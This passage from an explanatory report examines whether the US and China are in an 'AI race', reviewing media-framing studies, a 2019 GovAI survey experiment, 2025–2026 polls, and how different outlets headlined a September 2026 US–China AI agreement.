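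The Chinese outlets in this sample publish in English, largely for foreigners, so they are a poor guide to what people in China read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media by Van Noort, who found national pride and optimism and almost no discussion of risk. Coverage could express pride in Chinese technology with or without framing AI as a race. No known study counts how often Chinese-language news uses the race frame, so it is unclear whether Chinese readers see it more or less than Americans do.

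### Whether there is a race

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "race". In the mildest sense, it means that each government wants its companies to be ahead and tries to keep the other from catching up or pulling away. This is hard to deny, since the White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its plan, the United States restricts China's access to chips, and China's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

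A stronger claim is that both governments are trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at every intellectual task, because the winner would gain a permanent advantage. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to this view in November 2024. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to AGI.

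In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of a race for decisive advantage is false but could come true because people act on it. Jake Sullivan had the impression that Chinese companies were focusing on industrial uses of AI, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China.

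There is some evidence against him too. DeepSeek has long said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 of building artificial superintelligence. These are companies, not the Chinese state, but the American side of the supposed race also consists mainly of companies. A shortage of chips could make Chinese developers look less interested in AGI than they are, because a company without enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to work on applications that need fewer. And if the government had a secret AGI programme, it would not announce it.

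The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real. In a Hoover Institution working paper, he describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). He wrote this in June, when he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. The September agreement would not have changed that, since it doesn't limit what either country can build.

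American officials often cite the race as a reason to hurry. According to an article in Lawfare that disputes the idea of a race, Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz has used the race to argue against burdening developers with regulation.

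Chinese officials rarely describe AI this way in public. After the September summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington a way to achieve "global AI for good and for all", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This is weak evidence about what Beijing is doing, because China is behind and short of chips, and so has an obvious interest in describing AI as something everyone should share.

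#### Who benefits from the idea

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a US-China AI race to technology companies and investors, who spread it through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's article in The Wire China lists what companies ask for by citing the race, including energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two articles are not independent.

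The companies' interest in the story is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't make the story false. Computing power does matter, for example, even though chip manufacturers would say so either way.

#### Whether anybody can win

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenges the idea of a zero-sum race between two superpowers. One of the school's July essays compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, technologies with so many uses that countries gained by adopting them widely. A race in the strongest sense has a finish line, and no country reached one first with electricity.

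Defenders of the race framing could compare AI to the atomic bomb, but the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. They would have a better argument if AI could improve itself and turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, but nobody yet knows whether it will. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says people also disagree because the answer depends on whether they think the two countries are in an existential struggle. Someone who does will see nearly every Chinese advance as an American loss.

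A German study published in the journal Geopolitics takes a middle position. PEASEC, the research group behind it, writes in its summary, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, that governments rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders, and that economic and security interests mix with a wish for status. In a shorter German article, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) argue that the arms-race metaphor distorts how AI develops. They suggest "geopolitical innovation race" instead, which still uses the word "race".

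The United States and China are competing over AI, but the claim that both governments are racing to build AGI is unproven, particularly for China. A headline about an "AI race" could refer to either.

### What experiments and polls have measured

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of talking about an AI race from the dangers of the race itself and of somebody winning it. They argued that the talk alone could lead governments to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was seriously racing. By the payoff table in the opening section, coverage that lowered a government's confidence in its rival's caution from 70% to 60% would be enough to make it hurry. Such an effect is plausible, but somebody has to show that coverage changes people's beliefs at all.

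#### An experiment on arms-race messages

The closest test is a survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in January 2019. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000 (GovAI, 2019). The researchers registered their analysis in advance and randomly assigned people to four groups of about 500.

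According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the groups then read a short news article.

| Group | Argument in the article | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No article | Nobody |
| Nationalist | The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
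| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should be for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking |

The participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

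Most of the messages had little effect, but GovAI reports that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. Neither that article nor the nationalist one significantly changed support for cooperation. Americans on the whole weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation, and many saw no conflict between the two. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, or −0.12 in the group that read the Musk article.

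Oddly, the Musk article had an effect and the Hawking article did not, though both warned of a catastrophic war. The speaker may have mattered, or the Hawking article's appeal to common humanity may have weakened its warning. The difference could also be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements gives six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level about 26% of the time.

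A bigger problem is that all four groups, including the control group, had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment compares arguments about a race, so it can't show the effect of telling people about a race instead of, for example, a shared safety problem. It also measured what people wanted governments to do, not what they expected them to do.

GovAI did ask about expectations in a separate part of the survey. Participants' average estimates of the chance that the two countries could cooperate ranged from 40%, for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties, to 48%, for making AI systems follow human values. The researchers did not report whether these estimates differed depending on which article people had read. They planned to release the data, so others could check, provided participants answered this question after reading the articles.

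No known published experiment directly tests whether framing AI as a race lowers expectations of US–China cooperation. There is even less evidence about officials, whose expectations matter more for diplomacy than those of voters.

#### Newer polls

Polls since 2025 show that many Americans accept that AI is a contest. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. In the survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher out of ten, and the same share gave a six or higher when rating how concerned they would be if China led.

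However, these people did not necessarily want their own government in charge. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, they most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution or no oversight, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Each extra point on the scale for American leadership raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 18%, after controlling for other answers. Concern about China had no clear effect on that choice.

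This is decent evidence that wanting to win does not turn people against international institutions. It is weaker evidence about views on partnering with China, because the people who chose a "multinational partnership" may have been thinking of Britain, Japan and other allies.

According to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI regulation even when told it might mean giving up the American lead. Swartz works for Change Research, which ran the poll. The question was about rules at home, which a voter could support without trusting Beijing.

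Americans are also unsure who is winning. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. The measurements in the opening section put the United States ahead by roughly four to eight months. News about Chinese models catching up, officials' warnings, or the popularity of DeepSeek's app may have given people the wrong impression, but Pew did not ask where they got their ideas.

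That mistake could help or hurt cooperation. Someone who thinks the United States is behind may believe it can't risk restraint, or may welcome a deal that slows both countries. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. The overall figures obscure a large difference between parties, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying it was extremely or very important.

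No comparable Chinese poll or experiment is known. GovAI wrote in 2019 that it planned to survey people in China about cooperation on AI. Even a good survey there would have to deal with people's reluctance to contradict official policy. The Chinese government also answers to public opinion less directly than an elected government does.

### One agreement under five headlines

The September 2026 agreement allows a close comparison because each government wrote only three sentences about the dialogue and the incident channel, and news organisations based quite different headlines on them.

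| Publisher | Ownership | Words in the headline | Closest words in the official sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz, in Axios | Private | A dialogue "amid AI tensions" | Views on "risks and benefits" |
| Mint | Private | "US-China AI hotline?" | "Communication channel" |
| CBS News, with the Associated Press | Private | "AI safety channel" | Channel for "incidents" |
| ChinaTechNews | Private | "Vow Greater Cooperation", "Nuclear-Hotline-Style" | "Exchange views", "communication channel" |
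| The Express Tribune, with a report by Anadolu | Private newspaper, Turkish state-run agency | "Important pathway" for advancing AI | None, because the phrase comes from a later briefing |

The two governments had agreed only to establish a channel, but "hotline" suggests a line that already works and that someone always answers, probably with the two presidents at either end. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) went further than the other coverage by adding the nuclear comparison. It also quotes both governments' sentences in full, though, so anyone who kept reading could see how little those sentences contained.

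Axios's headline phrase "amid AI tensions", by contrast, emphasizes the rivalry. Berkowitz opens his explanation with Trump's view that what matters in the AI race is beating China. A reader who stopped there might mistake the agreement for a truce. But Berkowitz also reports that some people had compared the channel to a "red telephone" and that much was still unclear. Like several of the other articles, this one is more careful than its headline.

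Small changes in wording could alter the meaning too. When a correspondent for Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, asked Guo about the talks, Guo spoke of a pathway to AI "for good and for all", which is a claim about who benefits. The Express Tribune printed Anadolu's report under a headline about a pathway for "advancing AI", which sounds more like joint development of the technology.

Mint also printed AI-generated questions and answers with its article. One answer said that the term "super intelligence" reflected both leaders' views, but the article itself said that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's opinion. People who read only the questions and answers would think the two sides had agreed, when that was still in doubt.

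State funding did not predict exaggeration in this case. Xinhua called its version a list of "eight deliverables and understandings". The Korea Times, a private newspaper, stayed very close to the text with a headline that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish an AI communication channel. Readers still have reason to treat state outlets differently, because silence in one of them may be a political decision. Xinhua and Global Times belong to the Chinese party-state, and the American government funds VOA. These few examples are not a random sample of the coverage, so they show how headlines can differ but not which kind was most common.

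#### How both kinds of headline can mislead

Coverage can raise expectations too far as well as lower them. Before the Woodside summit in 2023, the South China Morning Post wrongly reported that a ban on AI in autonomous weapons was coming, so its readers had reason to think something had gone wrong when the presidents announced only talks. After the Shenzhen summit, TechRadar likewise treated Bessent's account as settled, with a headline saying that Trump and Xi had "agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI".

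The incident channel, which still had no office or starting date by 4 December, could produce the same disappointment. People who had read about a hotline in September might wrongly conclude that one side had broken its word, and those who had read about tensions might feel the agreement had never been serious.

A fairly cheap survey experiment could measure how such headlines affect expectations. Researchers could show each person one of the headlines or official sentences, chosen at random, and ask how likely they think either government is to warn the other of an AI incident within a year. If answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points around the average, about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions. Running the study in both English and Chinese would also fill the largest gap in the existing research.

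### Whether the press leads or follows

Even if everything above is true, journalists may have little influence on the rivalry, because they mostly repeat what powerful people say. Much of the evidence supports this. Imbrie and colleagues found that Trump appeared more often than anyone else in articles using the competition frame. The White House chose the phrase "Winning the Race" for its own plan, so a reporter who quotes it is describing American policy accurately, and leaving out the word "race" would make the article worse.

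In September 2026, officials also framed AI safety as part of the rivalry, so journalists did not need to invent that frame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stricter regulation of the most capable AI and for cooperation with China on such AI. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each side treated safety warnings as help for its rival. Amodei had made that framing easier by also warning that China must not become the dominant AI power.

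Journalists choose which official words to repeat. The White House fact sheet used "dialogue", "risks and benefits" and "communication channel", but some journalists chose "hotline" or "tensions" instead. Several officials are also usually saying different things. A reporter covering Shenzhen could lead with Trump's "joint guardrails" or with "Whoever wins SI wins", both from the same day.

Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign-policy specialists may have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a competition. After 2015, the competition frame became less common in specialist foreign-policy publications but remained the leading one in publications for general readers. Their suggestion is only a guess based on the order of events. Testing it would require dated speeches and articles, to see whether officials' language usually changes before or after the coverage does.

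Reporting seemed to lead policy at least once in 2026, when news of the Nvidia scandal probably helped end the delay of the rule on foreign data centres. But those reports influenced officials by revealing something they found embarrassing, and probably would have done so even if nobody had called AI a race.
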